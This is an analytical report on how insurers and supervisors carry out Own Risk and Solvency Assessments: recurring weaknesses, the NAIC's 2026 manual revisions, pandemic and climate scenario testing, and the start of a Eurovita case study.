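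Most of the Swedish firms said their ORSA results had affected their capital management, business planning and product design, citing reinsurance cover, dividends, growth targets and investment allocation as examples. After reading the reports, Finansinspektionen still questioned whether all insurers had made the ORSA a sufficient part of their planning. A few insurers in Hong Kong acknowledged that they had not yet used the results in business decisions and planned to wait for the new capital rules.

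Japan's supervisor, the Financial Services Agency, went further than the others and graded firms. For its *Overview of Results of ERM Assessment* (2016), it studied the ORSA reports of 8 insurance holding companies, 25 life insurers and 23 non-life insurers, held hearings with the firms, and placed each on a five-level scale. A level 1 insurer had problems with its financial soundness and a weak system for protecting it. A level 5 insurer held far more capital than its risks required and had a well-established way of using risk information to raise profits. The grades varied widely, and only a few of the 56 firms had built risk management into their governance and their whole business.

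The best Japanese firms, mainly large non-life groups, compared risk cultures before a merger, moved capital between subsidiaries according to risk and return, and used three-to-five-year simulations to make decisions. At many others, risk management was still only about staying solvent and did not influence business decisions. The industry as a whole was probably weaker than these results suggest, because the agency selected firms above a certain size. But the agency graded firms on profitable risk-taking as well as safety, so a cautious and very safe insurer could have received a middling grade.

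### Mild tests and missing risks

EIOPA wanted stress tests to fit the firm, allow for several bad events at once, and make realistic assumptions about how managers could respond. The reviews suggest that many tests fell short.

In Hong Kong, most insurers ran their own scenarios as well as those the supervisor prescribed, but many ran only one of their own. Most did not say how severe their scenarios were. Life insurers commonly used prescribed scenarios, or standard ones from actuarial guidance, in place of their own. A few insurers identified a key risk in their reports but did not stress test it. The supervisor praised one insurer that started from every risk in its assessment, explained which scenarios it selected, and justified their severity.

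Singapore's 2017 review found a similar habit. Taruc quotes the MAS as warning that insurers that used only its prescribed scenarios, without clear justification, might have missed others more relevant to them. The Hong Kong authority wants firms to run its prescribed scenarios even for minor risks, so that it can judge the resilience of the whole industry. But a firm may run the required set and not consider any other scenarios.

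American regulators read trial reports from volunteer insurers and found that leaving the choice to firms does not solve the problem either. The NAIC's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) Feedback Pilot Projects* (2014) suggests that insurers test combinations of events, such as a market fall together with a catastrophe, and test whether they would have enough cash, especially if they sell life insurance. A firm that tests each event alone would miss the failure in the coastal example. One supervisor in the IAIS's Asia-Oceania region has made reverse stress tests compulsory for all insurers and asks them to document how they would respond.

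Insurers give less attention to risks that the capital formula leaves out. EIOPA asked them to look harder at operational, emerging and cyber risks, and to use their own risk categories as well as those in the directive. In Hong Kong, insurers commonly measured only the risks in the formula, some merely repeated its headings, and most did not assess emerging risks such as climate change. Only a few general insurers there considered in their stress scenarios whether they would have enough cash. Singapore's insurers gave less thought to other risks than to financial ones. The Swedish answers were somewhat better, as 20 of the 31 insurers said they had identified risks outside the formula, such as liquidity risk and the risk of errors in their models, and most described these in words.

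EIOPA found that when an international group designs one assessment for all its insurance subsidiaries, a subsidiary's report doesn't always reflect its own important risks. An exposure that is trivial for a group with 50 billion in assets may be large enough to bankrupt a subsidiary. Some insurers in Hong Kong had adopted their group's risk limits, which were too loose to give any warning at the local firm. According to reg-monitoring's *ID 01/26 MAS Notice 126* (2026), an automated summary, Singapore's MAS issued a circular on 2 January 2026 about lapses at several insurers and reminded them not to rely fully on the group's report.

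### Statements without supporting detail

The American trial reviews show what regulators had trouble understanding when they first read such reports. PropertyCasualty360 (2012) reported that more than a dozen insurers volunteered sample reports in 2012 under a confidentiality agreement, and that regulators reviewed them one by one over two days. Regulators repeated the exercise in 2013. *The Continuing Challenges with ORSA* (2014), by the accounting firm EisnerAmper, lists 14 participating insurers or groups in the first year and 22 in the second. The reports varied widely.

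The regulators published 29 observations from the two rounds. Several concern presentation, such as adding a table of contents or a glossary. Others concern a lack of substance. Some insurers said they had risk limits but not what the limits were. Others described business units without saying which insurance companies belonged to them, which makes a report harder to use for a state regulator responsible for particular companies. Regulators also asked insurers to explain how they calculated their capital figures and any saving from diversification.

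A report that says only that limits exist can satisfy a checklist, but the reader can't tell whether anyone would notice a breach. The Hong Kong reviewers found the same fault in stated limits such as "maintain a sound capital position", which are too vague for any board to tell when the firm has breached them. Some Hong Kong insurers used the executive summary only to declare that they complied with the guideline. Better firms set three to five bands of capital, listed what managers could do in each band, and named the committee that would take over as capital fell. Such a plan can still fail, but a supervisor can later check whether the firm followed it.

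The NAIC advised insurers to build the report from the risk reporting their boards already received, and warned them not to treat it as a "regulator only compliance report". If directors and the regulator read essentially the same material, the firm saves work and is less able to write a flattering version for outsiders. But managers who know the regulator will read the board's papers may become more guarded with the board too.

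The American evidence has two weaknesses. The insurers were volunteers, so they were probably better prepared than average. The regulators also did not publish how many reports had each fault, so their list shows what can go wrong but not how often.

### How well supervisors do their part

A report improves only if somebody competent reads it and responds. By the end of 2016, 23 of the 31 European authorities had given individual feedback to insurers and 20 had given public feedback, for example in open letters or at workshops. Eighteen had done both. The number that had given at least one kind is therefore

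23 + 20 − 18 = 25,

which leaves six that had given neither. Individual feedback ranged from a written letter to a telephone call.

Six authorities had given no feedback after one year, though some may still have been reading the reports. An insurer that files a long report and hears nothing back learns that the report's quality doesn't matter much. Public feedback can't replace individual feedback, because an insurer that reads "some firms rely too much on the standard formula" can easily assume this means other firms. EIOPA expected authorities to give more detailed, individual feedback to the insurers they supervised more closely. That makes sense with limited staff, but it means small firms, which had more trouble with the process, may get the least help.

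In the IAIS's 2024 peer review, the 64% that fully observed the ORSA standard were supervisory authorities, not insurers, so the result says less about the quality of the reports than it may suggest. An authority is graded on whether it has the legal power and the practices to make insurers perform the assessment, and it could do well even if the reports it receives are thin. A well-run insurer in a country without the requirement may also carry out a similar assessment voluntarily, which the grade would not reflect.

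All 13 Western European authorities observed or largely observed the wider IAIS principle on risk management, the best result of any region. But EIOPA and the Swedish supervisor had earlier found shallow assessments in countries with much the same rules. Those findings date from 2017 and 2019, so practice may have improved before the grading, but a grade for having the rule doesn't show whether it did.

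In the peer review, more than 20% of authorities received the lowest grade on the standard that makes the board and senior management responsible for the assessment. The IAIS also urged authorities without clear legal powers to establish a formal way to review insurers' risk management and make them fix problems promptly. Without such powers, a supervisor who finds problems in a report may only be able to discuss them with the insurer.

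Some authorities use meetings and examinations as well as the reports. One supervisor in the offshore and Caribbean region meets the chief risk officers of its most important insurers every year to discuss what has changed and gauge the insurers' risk culture. A North American authority sends examiners to test how risk management works inside the firm and passes their findings to the analysts who read the next ORSA report. These methods can reveal gaps between a report and the firm's practice that are rarely visible from the report alone. The peer review does not measure whether these methods lead to better assessments.

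### Recurring weaknesses, and whether they have faded

The table lists weaknesses that supervisors in several places reported. The number of places listed for a weakness does not measure how common it is among insurers, because most reviewers did not publish counts and the Isle of Man authority said it wrote its report on an "exception only" basis.

| Weakness | Where supervisors reported it | Typical sign |
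|---|---|---|
| Board challenge is missing or hard to verify | EU, Sweden, Singapore | Minutes record approval and the capital ratio, but no questions about assumptions |
| Results do not reach business decisions | EU, Sweden, Japan, a few firms in Hong Kong | Risk management stays with the solvency staff |
| The capital figure comes from the legal formula or an unexplained margin | EU, Sweden, Hong Kong | The insurer's need equals the SCR, or a round percentage of it |
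| Stress tests are too few or too generic | EU, Hong Kong, Singapore | The insurer runs only prescribed scenarios, or one of its own |
| Risks outside the formula get little attention | EU, Hong Kong, Singapore | The report repeats the formula's headings |
| A group's assessment hides a subsidiary's risks | EU, Hong Kong, Singapore | The local firm adopts the group's report or its risk limits |
| Statements lack supporting detail | US, Sweden, Hong Kong | The report mentions risk limits without giving them |

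None of these reviews reports measuring the same firms twice in the same way, so none can show whether insurers' assessments have improved. Singapore comes closest, because the same supervisor reviewed the same market again after eight and a half years. In 2017 it found that insurers generally met the requirements but should improve their stress tests and board discussions. In January 2026, when the requirement had been in force for about twelve years, the supervisor's reviews of recent reports found missing stress tests and misunderstandings of the risk management rules, according to Regulation Asia's *Monetary Authority of Singapore*. According to that article's headline, the authority warned against box-ticking.

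These lapses count against the idea that such faults disappear by themselves once firms are used to the exercise. They do not prove that Singapore's insurers got worse, since the several insurers involved may not be the ones that did badly in 2017, and a supervisor naturally writes a circular about failures rather than successes. Also in 2026, (Re)in Asia reported that the authority was urging insurers to go beyond stress tests done mainly for regulatory submissions and to design more detailed ones around their own exposures.

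The narrowing gap under the ORSA's British predecessor is still the clearest numerical improvement, and other signs of progress are partial. EisnerAmper describes an improvement between the two American pilots, but its figures measure participation, which rose from 12 states to 16 and from 14 insurers to 22, rather than the quality of the reports. A later NAIC survey about its guidance manual, which drew 25 responses (NAIC, 2026) and closed in November 2025, collected views on the instructions and did not grade reports either. EIOPA (2025) does report progress in insurers' assessments since 2021 on one subject, climate change.

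Supervisors could find out more with information they already hold. An authority could use Japan's five-level scale, for instance, to grade the same insurers every few years and publish how many had moved up or down, without revealing any firm's report. It would have to keep the criteria fixed for the comparison to be fair. Japan's Financial Services Agency said in 2016 that it might revise its criteria as insurers' practices developed. That is sensible for encouraging better work, but it makes later grades harder to compare with earlier ones.

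## What insurers and US state regulators say about the exercise

In 2025 the NAIC asked people who write or read American ORSA reports what they thought of its guidance manual. The survey closed on 21 November and drew 25 responses from insurers, trade associations, state regulators and the NAIC's own staff. The comments appear without names in the NAIC's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) Implementation (E) Subgroup* (2026), the papers for a meeting on 11 June 2026, but the wording usually shows whether they came from the industry or from regulators.

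### Too thin for regulators, too detailed for insurers

One regulator wrote that some reports from newer filers were "a little bit light", and that other insurers had removed significant amounts of information because the manual called for a "high-level summary". The regulator often had to ask for more detail, and wanted the NAIC to drop the word "summary", including from the report's title.

Another regulator saw the most variation in Section 2, which assesses each material risk. Some insurers described a risk in three words, such as "interest rate risk", while others sent dashboards or full narratives. The regulator suspected that firms either struggled with this section or did not want to put in the effort, but admitted not knowing what a best-practice answer would look like, having seen only the reports of insurers based in one state. A third respondent, apparently also a reviewer, said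 that many companies fail to describe how they check their models, possibly because they overlook the instruction in the manual's prose. This respondent asked for a checklist for each section.

Insurers had the opposite complaint. One said that states were asking for detailed breakdowns that took a lot of work and played no part in how the company managed its risks. It thought this moved away from the "Own" in ORSA. Risk-based capital (RBC), the formula behind American capital requirements, has five components for health insurers. In another comment, the respondent had heard that regulators might want all five for every stress scenario. For an insurer with eight scenarios, doing this for each year of a three-year plan would mean producing 5 × 8 × 3 = 120 figures.

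A health insurer said that its peers' reports ranged from a handful of pages to more than 500, and that the length did not always match the size or complexity of the company. It attributed this to regulators rarely letting insurers remove material they had included before. If that is right, a cautious insurer has a reason not to volunteer new analysis, because it would probably have to keep including it in later years.

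Both complaints can be true, since the short reports and the 500-page ones come from different firms. Not every insurer wanted more freedom. One respondent asked whether regulators would like to see specific scenarios, and another asked which capital levels to show. Following the regulator's choice is safer for the insurer, but choosing the scenarios is where the insurer's own knowledge matters most.

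The survey can't show how common any of these problems are. Respondents chose to answer, and there were only 25 responses, compared with the roughly 300 reports that insurers file each year. Several comments are so alike that they may come from the same respondent. Insurers and regulators also have a stake in the results, because insurers pay for each additional table while regulators get it free. The most credible remarks are therefore those that don't serve the speaker's interests, such as the regulator's admission about best practice or the health insurer's acknowledgement that the ORSA is valuable to its own organization.

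### Free format or fixed template

The comments point to a dilemma. With a free format, the coastal insurer from the earlier example could write only "storm risk". A template could prevent that by requiring the largest expected storm loss, the reinsurance that would cover it and the capital that would remain. Regulators could then compare insurers and quickly spot a missing answer.

But the insurer's most important finding was that an ordinary storm and an ordinary market fall could cause a breach if they came in the same year. A template with one row for storms and another for markets would have no row for the combination. Staff who fill in every row may also think they have finished. Supervisors had already seen something similar when some insurers ran prescribed stress tests instead of their own.

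Published examples pose a milder version of this risk. One survey respondent thought the industry would find them helpful, but worried that insurers would treat them as a "safe harbor" and disclose nothing beyond them. A template probably helps careless firms most, because it sets a minimum, and harms careful firms most, because it takes time away from their own analysis.

In a comment letter included in the NAIC's *Joint Meeting of the Group Solvency Issues (E) Working Group* (2026), Missouri's insurance department suggested a way to reduce the conflict. Its actuary Julie Lederer proposed that every insurer estimate how much capital each risk could cost it, using a method that suits the firm. An insurer with a sophisticated model could run thousands of simulations and read the loss off the resulting curve. One without such a model could describe perhaps ten scenarios for the next twelve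 months, say which it thinks most likely, and estimate the loss in each. The proposal sets the question and the form of the answer but lets the insurer choose the scenarios. It would rule out a three-word description of interest rate risk, although an insurer could still choose ten mild scenarios.

### What the NAIC changed

NAIC staff divided the survey comments into straightforward edits, which could go into the manual's December 2026 edition, and harder questions for later. The NAIC published its proposed edits in June and took comments on them until 13 July. The table lists the main proposed edits.

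| Edit proposed in June 2026 | Whom it favours | What the NAIC did in July |
|---|---|---|
| Organize the report around four questions: what the key risks are, how large they are, what controls exist, and how much capital they require | Regulators, mildly, since it gives a common outline but no set answers | Adopted it |
| Remove "high-level summary" from the instructions for Sections 1 and 2, and expect "sufficient details" | Regulators | Adopted it, but kept the report's title |
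| Describe general controls in Section 1 and the controls on each key risk in Section 2 | Regulators | Adopted it |
| Define "normal" conditions as the baseline or budgeted amount for a risk | Both | Adopted it |
| Explain at the start any issue that affects the whole report, such as a group's reliance on dividends | Regulators | Adopted it as encouragement and shortened one example |
| Mention that some insurers send a copy with tracked changes | Regulators, who can review it faster | Dropped it for now |
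| Follow any filing date that the state has set, with a note that early filing helps oversight | Regulators | Adopted it despite industry objections |
| Note that projections should generally cover the same period as the business plan | Regulators | Dropped it |
| Show how much capital each material risk requires, now and over the business plan | Regulators | Adopted it in softer wording |
| Let large international groups use the Group Capital Calculation, a standard NAIC method, to report their regulatory capital | Insurers, who can reuse existing work | Adopted it |
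| Define several terms and supply a model attestation for the risk officer to sign | Both | Adopted it |

Most of the edits favour regulators, as you would expect from an association of regulators. The model attestation comes closest to a template, but form-filling does little harm here because the attestation is a standard statement that needs no original thought. One survey respondent said companies had been leaving it out. The regulator who wanted the word "summary" removed got only part of the request, because the manual's introduction still calls for a "high-level ORSA Summary Report".

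### The dispute over capital by risk

The capital breakdown drew the strongest objections. A training presentation in the NAIC's *Financial Condition (E) Committee* (2026), a collection of minutes and papers, illustrates why regulators want it. In its example, an insurer's required capital rises about 5% in a year, from 1,861 to 1,956. The breakdown shows that the amount for catastrophes rises about 25%, from 678 to 850. A larger saving from diversification hides most of that increase in the total.

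The American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), a trade association, replied that insurers usually plan for total capital, and that dividing the total among risks could be an "artificial exercise". Simple arithmetic supports part of this objection. Take the earlier insurer that needs 80 million against market losses and 60 million against heavy claims, but only 100 million against both because the two are unrelated. One way to divide the 100 million is in proportion to the separate needs, which gives market risk

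100 × 80 ÷ (80 + 60) ≈ 57 million.

Another common method asks how much the total would grow if each risk grew slightly. For unrelated risks, this gives market risk

80² ÷ 100 = 64 million.

The remainder, either 43 or 36 million, goes to claims. Both divisions are valid, so a figure for "the capital allocated to market risk" depends partly on convention.

In its June draft, the NAIC asked for the capital "allocated to" each risk. It responded by asking instead, in the adopted text, how each risk "contributes to" the overall calculation. An insurer could apparently satisfy this by reporting 80 million for one risk, 60 million for the other and a saving of 40 million from diversification, without dividing the saving between the two. The NAIC also let insurers choose their own measure of capital.

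It did not accept the industry's more important requests. The ACLI wanted to limit the breakdown to insurers that already use one internally. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), another trade body, wanted the manual to say that insurers "may" provide it rather than "should". Either change would have let an insurer with only a single total keep reporting just that.

The regulators seem to have the better argument, because a board probably can't decide which risks to reduce without knowing roughly which ones use up its capital. But the new instruction doesn't guarantee that the board will use the table, and some insurers may well produce it only for the regulator, as the survey respondents warned.

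### Adopted, with the hardest questions left open

The two NAIC groups responsible for the manual unanimously adopted the revision on 23 July 2026. Their parent committee did the same on 14 August, in a package that it considered technical and noncontroversial, although the ACLI had strongly recommended postponing the capital breakdown. NAIC members then had ten days to comment. Under the procedure in the NAIC's *Financial Condition (E) Committee Technical Changes* (2025), which covers the previous round, any item that draws an objection goes to a joint meeting of the NAIC's executive committee and full membership, and the rest count as adopted. An objection was unlikely after three unanimous votes. The NAIC normally publishes the manual around 15 December.

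The revision does not settle whether insurers should write their reports freely or follow a template. The NAIC left the checklist, the expected depth of Section 2 and the choice of specific stress scenarios to drafting groups that were due to start in September. The groups will also consider whether insurers should rate the effectiveness of their own risk management, and whether stress tests should show if the insurer would keep paying dividends. One respondent had complained that companies often assume dividends will continue whatever the stress results, even though a company in trouble would cut them. Regulators will organize the work first and invite the industry to join later.

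The industry has not settled on what it wants either. At the June meeting, the ACLI asked for more examples of controls and capital breakdowns. Bruce Jenson of the NAIC replied that regulators were careful with examples because they did not want to be too prescriptive. But in its comment letter a month later, the ACLI itself warned against being prescriptive.

Regulators may also improve the reports by learning from one another. Six states planned to have fellow regulators evaluate their ORSA reviews at a session in Kansas City in August 2026, and the NAIC intended to share the good practices it found with other regulators. This would help reviewers who had seen reports from only one state, without making the manual longer.

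### What Irish insurers said

Irish insurers gave a more favourable account in Milliman's *2024 ORSA barometer survey for insurers in Ireland* (2024). Milliman is a consultancy that works for insurers and has done independent reviews of their ORSAs. It surveyed more than 100 people in risk, actuarial, finance, legal and other roles, including senior executives and independent directors. For most questions, they rated statements about the ORSA, listed its scenarios and uses, or said which parts needed improvement.

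Nearly 90% of survey participants rated their agreement at 4 or 5 out of 5 when asked whether the board and senior management understand the ORSA's output well. Executives and independent directors agreed most strongly, but they were rating their own understanding. The survey counted people rather than companies, so one insurer could appear several times, and some participants were consultants. People who care about the ORSA were probably more likely to take part.

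Some participants had complaints similar to the American ones. Several wanted shorter reports because they tend to grow every year. Others said that the increasing number of regulatory requirements could conflict with the ORSA's purpose as the firm's own assessment. Because these complaints arose under a different legal regime, the wording of the American manual is less likely to be their only cause.

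Insurers in the survey most often said they had used the ORSA for recent decisions about dividends, growth strategy and other ways of managing capital. This is the survey's closest evidence on whether the ORSA changes decisions, but an insurer can use the ORSA for a decision without changing the decision. If the coastal insurer plans a dividend, runs it through its stress tests and pays what it had planned, it can truthfully say that it used the ORSA. The check may still have been worthwhile, since it could have revealed a problem.

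Milliman did not ask how insurers used their ORSA results, but it concluded from participants' written comments that the ORSA generally helps them understand the risks of a strategic decision but is "not necessarily a driver of strategic change". Executives and independent directors ranked the ORSA's use in strategic decisions as the area most in need of improvement, while actuarial and finance staff put the efficiency of their models first. The directors' answer deserves some weight because it implies criticism of their own work. Still, the demand for change was mild, with every area averaging between 2 and 3 on a five-point scale across all participants.

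A more revealing survey would ask directors to name the last decision that the ORSA changed and say what management had proposed beforehand. A supervisor could then check the answer against the dated board papers.

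## How the assessments handled the pandemic, climate change and failing insurers

Since 2020, a pandemic, a changing climate and a sharp rise in interest rates have tested insurers' assessments harder than surveys could. The pandemic and climate change are especially useful tests because insurers had few past losses to learn from, and AI labs have the same problem when they assess catastrophic risks.

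### Why capital formulas miss new risks

*Emerging Risks in EU and U.S. Insurance Regulation* (Hausruckinger and Hanika, 2026) explains why capital formulas handle new and fast-changing risks badly. Regulators mostly derive the numbers in these formulas from historical data. To calculate its capital for mortality risk, for example, an EU insurer works out how much more it would owe if death rates immediately and permanently rose by 15%. Nobody can choose such a percentage with much confidence for a kind of loss that has hardly happened yet. As of 2025, neither the EU formula nor the American one had a separate component for cyber risk.

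Regulators can update a formula, but usually only after a risk has become obvious. Crypto-assets are a current example. An EU insurer that holds €10 million of them needs €8 million of capital if it classifies them as intangible assets. If it classifies them as a type of equity, it needs €4.9 million, before any saving from diversification. EIOPA has proposed requiring €10 million in both cases, but the rules have not yet changed.

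Hausruckinger and Hanika therefore consider the ORSA a key tool for such risks, because it covers every material risk and looks more than a year ahead. They add that some insurers may treat it as a compliance exercise. Managers under pressure for short-term results have little reason to pay for protection against a loss that may come after they have left. In a 2015 Casualty Actuarial Society survey that Hausruckinger and Hanika cite, insurers most often gave regulatory compliance as their reason for doing an ORSA, and 77% said it had changed their assessment of capital adequacy slightly or not at all. American insurers filed their first reports that year, so the survey may have come too early to detect much change, and insurers that already had a good process had little to change.

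Supervisors can also act on a risk that the formula misses. In 2023, the German supervisor gave the life insurer Signal Iduna a capital add-on because of weaknesses in its IT security. Managers therefore have reason to fear an add-on, although the supervisor may not have learned of these weaknesses from an ORSA.

### Pandemic scenarios before 2020

The most direct evidence on what ORSA reports contained comes from South Africa. Jewell and Ahmed (2021), in *When the improbable happens*, describe the accounting firm KPMG's reviews of insurers' reports. Only three of 19 reports from before COVID-19 included a pandemic scenario. Those scenarios allowed for more deaths and claims and for a weaker economy, but their assumptions were generally milder than what happened. They covered only one year and often left out the severe effects of a lockdown on the economy and people's mental health.

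LIMRA (2020), an industry association whose members include life insurers, reported a very different figure on 6 March 2020: 91% of the financial services companies in its quick survey said they had a pandemic stress scenario. One likely reason for the gap is that life insurers pay out when people die, so a pandemic is an obvious scenario for them to test. LIMRA also asked companies what they had, while KPMG looked at what insurers had written in their ORSAs, and an insurer can run a pandemic test without including it there. Neither figure describes the whole insurance industry.

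A company could have a pandemic scenario and still not recognize a pandemic when it came. In the LIMRA survey, conducted shortly before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, 39% of companies compared the outbreak to a moderate pandemic like SARS and 26% to a severe flu season. Only 16% thought it could become a severe pandemic, deadlier than either.

Their scenarios may also have concentrated on the wrong losses. According to Hausruckinger and Hanika, deaths from COVID-19 cost life insurers less than first expected, while the temporary fall in markets hurt insurers broadly. Other insurers had disputes over event cancellation and business interruption insurance, which replaces a company's income when it has to close. An insurer could have estimated deaths correctly and still missed an expensive ambiguity in its own contracts.

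The Central Bank of Ireland's *The Insurance Quarterly* (2020) says that although no one could have foreseen the specifics of COVID-19, firms should already have considered situations with a similar impact. This standard is reasonable, and an insurer could have met it without mentioning a virus, for instance by testing what would happen if markets crashed, claims jumped and sales collapsed in the same year.

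Many firms did not combine events in this way. Milliman's *ORSA considerations for 2021 preparation* (2021) summarizes a 2020 review in which BaFin, the German supervisor, found that insurers very often tested single factors, such as a fall in share prices, but rarely combined market losses with insurance losses. Some had not defined how they chose a stress test for a given risk. The pandemic put insurers through the kind of combination that the coastal insurer found with its reverse stress test. Yet the Central Bank of Ireland's *The Insurance Quarterly* (December 2021) still criticized analyses that did not properly consider how stresses were linked and what they would do together.

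### How reports changed during the pandemic

All the South African insurers in KPMG's next review included COVID-19 in some way. They added market crashes like that of 2008, higher unemployment, fraud, and customers cancelling their policies. Among insurers that put numbers on such scenarios, over half projected that their capital would fall below their own target, though only one projected a breach of the legal minimum. That is useful for a board to know, because it suggests many of the targets were too low to absorb a pandemic. But including a pandemic was much easier in 2020 than in 2019, so the new scenarios are only weak evidence that these insurers had become better at anticipating the next surprise.

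European insurers had enough capital overall. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Survey on how Solvency II measures worked during COVID-19* (2021) covered 14 countries in November 2020. Respondents generally considered the standard formula adequate, including its allowance for pandemics. They valued the ORSA for examining what the formula could not, such as government intervention and managers' own responses. These are the views of actuaries, who help to produce both calculations. The survey also notes that governments and the European Central Bank had changed the pandemic's effect on claims and markets in "previously unimagined ways". Insurers might have needed more capital without that help.

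Some supervisors sought new assessments before the next annual report. The survey lists national measures that include an extra ORSA, to be completed before the end of 2020, and weekly stress tests from mid-March to mid-June, which combined a 15% fall in share prices with a small shift in interest rates. France postponed its deadline for the 2020 ORSA to 31 December so that insurers could assess the effect of the pandemic. An assessment that takes months to prepare can help a board get ready for a crisis but is too slow to track one week by week.

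EIOPA's *Supervisory Statement on ORSA in the Context of COVID-19* (2021), adopted on 16 June 2021, came more than a year after the first lockdowns. It told national supervisors what to expect of insurers, and several points correspond closely to weaknesses in the earlier scenarios:

- Most insurers should look at least three years ahead and include second-order effects.
- An insurer that the pandemic could materially affect should test several degrees of severity.
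- The assessment should cover possible lawsuits over what policies cover, and insurers should consider whether their contracts need clearer wording.
- Insurers should recalculate both their capital and their SCR under each scenario, in proportion to the risk.
- If a scenario threatens the solvency ratio, managers should plan a response and consider whether it would still be possible in a crisis.

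EIOPA also expected insurers to keep checking whether their risks had changed enough to need an extra ORSA, which could be limited to the affected areas. The advice is sensible, and EIOPA wrote that it would apply to similar situations in future. But for the pandemic, it came too late to test whether insurers would have thought of these things on their own.

### Climate change before and after a specific request

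Climate change offers a better test, because EIOPA measured insurers' reports, asked for something specific, and then measured again. The first measurement appears in an annex to EIOPA's *Opinion on the supervision of the use of climate change risk scenarios* (2021). National authorities in 30 countries had analysed the 2019 ORSAs of 1,682 insurers, about three-quarters of those under Solvency II. No more than 13% referred to climate scenarios, and even that figure includes some reports that only mentioned or discussed climate risk. Where the authorities found any climate analysis, 42% of it included numbers. If both percentages describe the same reports, the share of all reports with a quantitative climate analysis was at most

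0.13 × 0.42 ≈ 5.5%.

Many insurers acknowledged climate change in a section on emerging risks, but in generic terms that did not address their own business. Their reasons for not analyzing it further included poor data, the large number of variables, and a planning period of only three to five years. Even when insurers did quantify climate risk, their analyses were often hard to distinguish from ordinary storm and flood tests.

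A few insurers did much better. One ran a reverse stress test that combined four European windstorms in a single year with a reinsurer's default and a financial crisis. Its reinsurance had run out by the fourth storm. Another used a high-emissions pathway from the UN's climate panel and raised its projected flood losses by 38%. So at least some firms could do this analysis in 2019.

In an opinion published in April 2021, EIOPA asked supervisors to expect every insurer to assess whether climate change was a material risk to it. Insurers that concluded it was not had to explain why. The others were to test at least two long-term scenarios where appropriate, one with warming below 2°C and one with warming above it. In the first, a rapid move away from fossil fuels could reduce the value of an insurer's investments. In the second, worse floods and storms could raise its claims. EIOPA accepted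 that long-term projections would be less precise than a three-year plan, and that insurers new to the exercise could start with mostly qualitative analysis.

### The industry's objection

The trade body Insurance Europe opposed parts of this from the start. Its response to the draft opinion, *Insurers warn EIOPA against prescriptiveness in ORSA climate risk requirements*, argued that the decision to run climate scenarios should remain with the insurer, which knows its own risks and location. When EIOPA drafted more detailed guidance on the analysis, Insurance Europe welcomed the paper but repeated the objection. Its *Insurers raise concerns about aspects of EIOPA’s climate change ORSA guidance* (2022) warned that the guidance could become a de facto standard, because supervisors could demand a justification from any insurer that departed from it. That would contradict the idea of an insurer's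 own analysis.

The worry is reasonable, since some insurers in Hong Kong and Singapore had let prescribed stress tests replace their own. But insurers had already been free to decide how to cover climate risk, which was in effect the approach Insurance Europe preferred, and most of them wrote generic text or nothing.

### What changed, and for whom

The second measurement took place in 2024. According to EIOPA's *Public Statement on the Monitoring Exercise on the Use of Climate Change* (2025), most insurers in the sample now included climate scenarios, and many used numbers. EIOPA also judged that the analysis had become better and deeper.

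| | 2019 reports | 2024 monitoring exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Share of insurers covered | About 75% | About 26% |
| Share of the market covered | Over 80% | About 85% |
| Insurers using climate scenarios | At most 13% | "Most" |
| Type of analysis | 58% purely qualitative, where there was any | "Many" quantitative |

The samples make the change hard to measure. The second exercise covered far fewer insurers but slightly more of the market, so it concentrated on large firms, which can more easily afford this work. Suppose that "most" meant just over half of the sample, and that no insurer outside it used climate scenarios. The share among all insurers would then be just over

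0.26 × 0.5 = 13%,

which is no higher than the old upper limit. That extreme case is very unlikely, because some insurers outside the sample surely used scenarios too. But the published results do not give the size of the improvement, and EIOPA itself noted that smaller insurers may need further study.

The content of large insurers' reports almost certainly changed, but it is less clear how much of the change was due to EIOPA's request. Hausruckinger and Hanika conclude that detailed guidance can be effective, but there was no comparison group of insurers that did not receive the request. European sustainability rules were also changing in those years, and better public climate scenarios had become available. Still, the new reports contain much of what EIOPA specifically asked for, so the request probably played a part.

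Insurance Europe's fear of uniformity had not come true by 2024. Many insurers used scenarios from an international network of central banks and supervisors, but others chose assumptions to suit their own circumstances. EIOPA was more concerned about too much variation. In several cases, countries whose insurers had comparable exposures reached different conclusions about whether climate risk was material. An insurer that finds the risk immaterial doesn't have to run the long-term scenarios, so a firm that can justify a high threshold for materiality can avoid the work without having to choose a mild scenario.

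The evidence that decisions changed is weaker. EIOPA reported that a growing number of insurers linked their climate assessments to defined management actions, and that climate findings increasingly influenced strategy. But it did not publish a count or describe a decision that an insurer had changed. It also said that some parts of the market still made limited use of climate risks in strategy and capital planning, partly because long-term scenarios did not match the shorter period covered by business plans.

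Irish reviews reached similar conclusions. William Fry's *Central Bank of Ireland Publishes Final Insurance Newsletter for 2025* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that insurers' analysis of indirect climate effects was still weak. The Central Bank also wanted firms that had relied on consultants to bring the work in-house in the long term. Three months later, it asked insurers to improve their climate risk indicators and report them regularly to boards, according to William Fry's *Central Bank Publishes First Insurance Newsletter of 2026* (2026). Without regular reports, directors have little basis for acting on climate risks between annual assessments.

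The EU has since written the request for two long-term climate scenarios into the amending directive mentioned earlier, the Solvency II Review Directive, (EU) 2025/2. The duty starts in January 2027, so the progress EIOPA found in 2024 came before it took effect, although insurers may have known it was coming. Hausruckinger and Hanika note that the directive also names pandemics and inflation as matters for the ORSA. Climate change, pandemics and inflation had all caused insurers trouble or drawn wide attention before legislators listed them. Listing known risks makes them harder to ignore, but insurers will still have to look for new ones themselves.

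### The failure of Eurovita

A failed insurer's old ORSA reports could show whether anyone had seen the danger. Eurovita, an Italian life insurer owned by the private equity firm Cinven, is a good case to examine because it failed in 2023 after years under Solvency II.

*Milliman Lunchtime Webinar* (Clarke, Meghen and Balestreri, 2024) gives a consultancy's account of what went wrong at Eurovita. The company had several hundred million euros of liabilities from life policies, some of which guaranteed a return of 4%. It had assumed that all these customers would cash in their policies after a certain period, such as 20 to 25 years. Customers who stayed longer would keep earning the guaranteed return, so the company had heavily underestimated what it would owe. According to the slides, Cinven's funds lacked the cash to add capital once the problem was understood, and they bought more insurers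 to dilute the problem.

Interest rates then rose sharply in 2022. Rising rates reduce the value of existing bonds and encourage savers to move their money somewhere that pays more. Eurovita had promised many customers a fixed amount if they cashed in early, so many withdrawals at once would have forced it to sell bonds at a loss. The table gives its position in millions of euros.

| Date | Capital | SCR | Solvency ratio |
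|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 738 | 428 | 172% |
| December 2021 | 631 | 471 | 134% |
| September 2022 | 444 | 499 | 89% |
| November 2022 | 511 | 461 | 111% |

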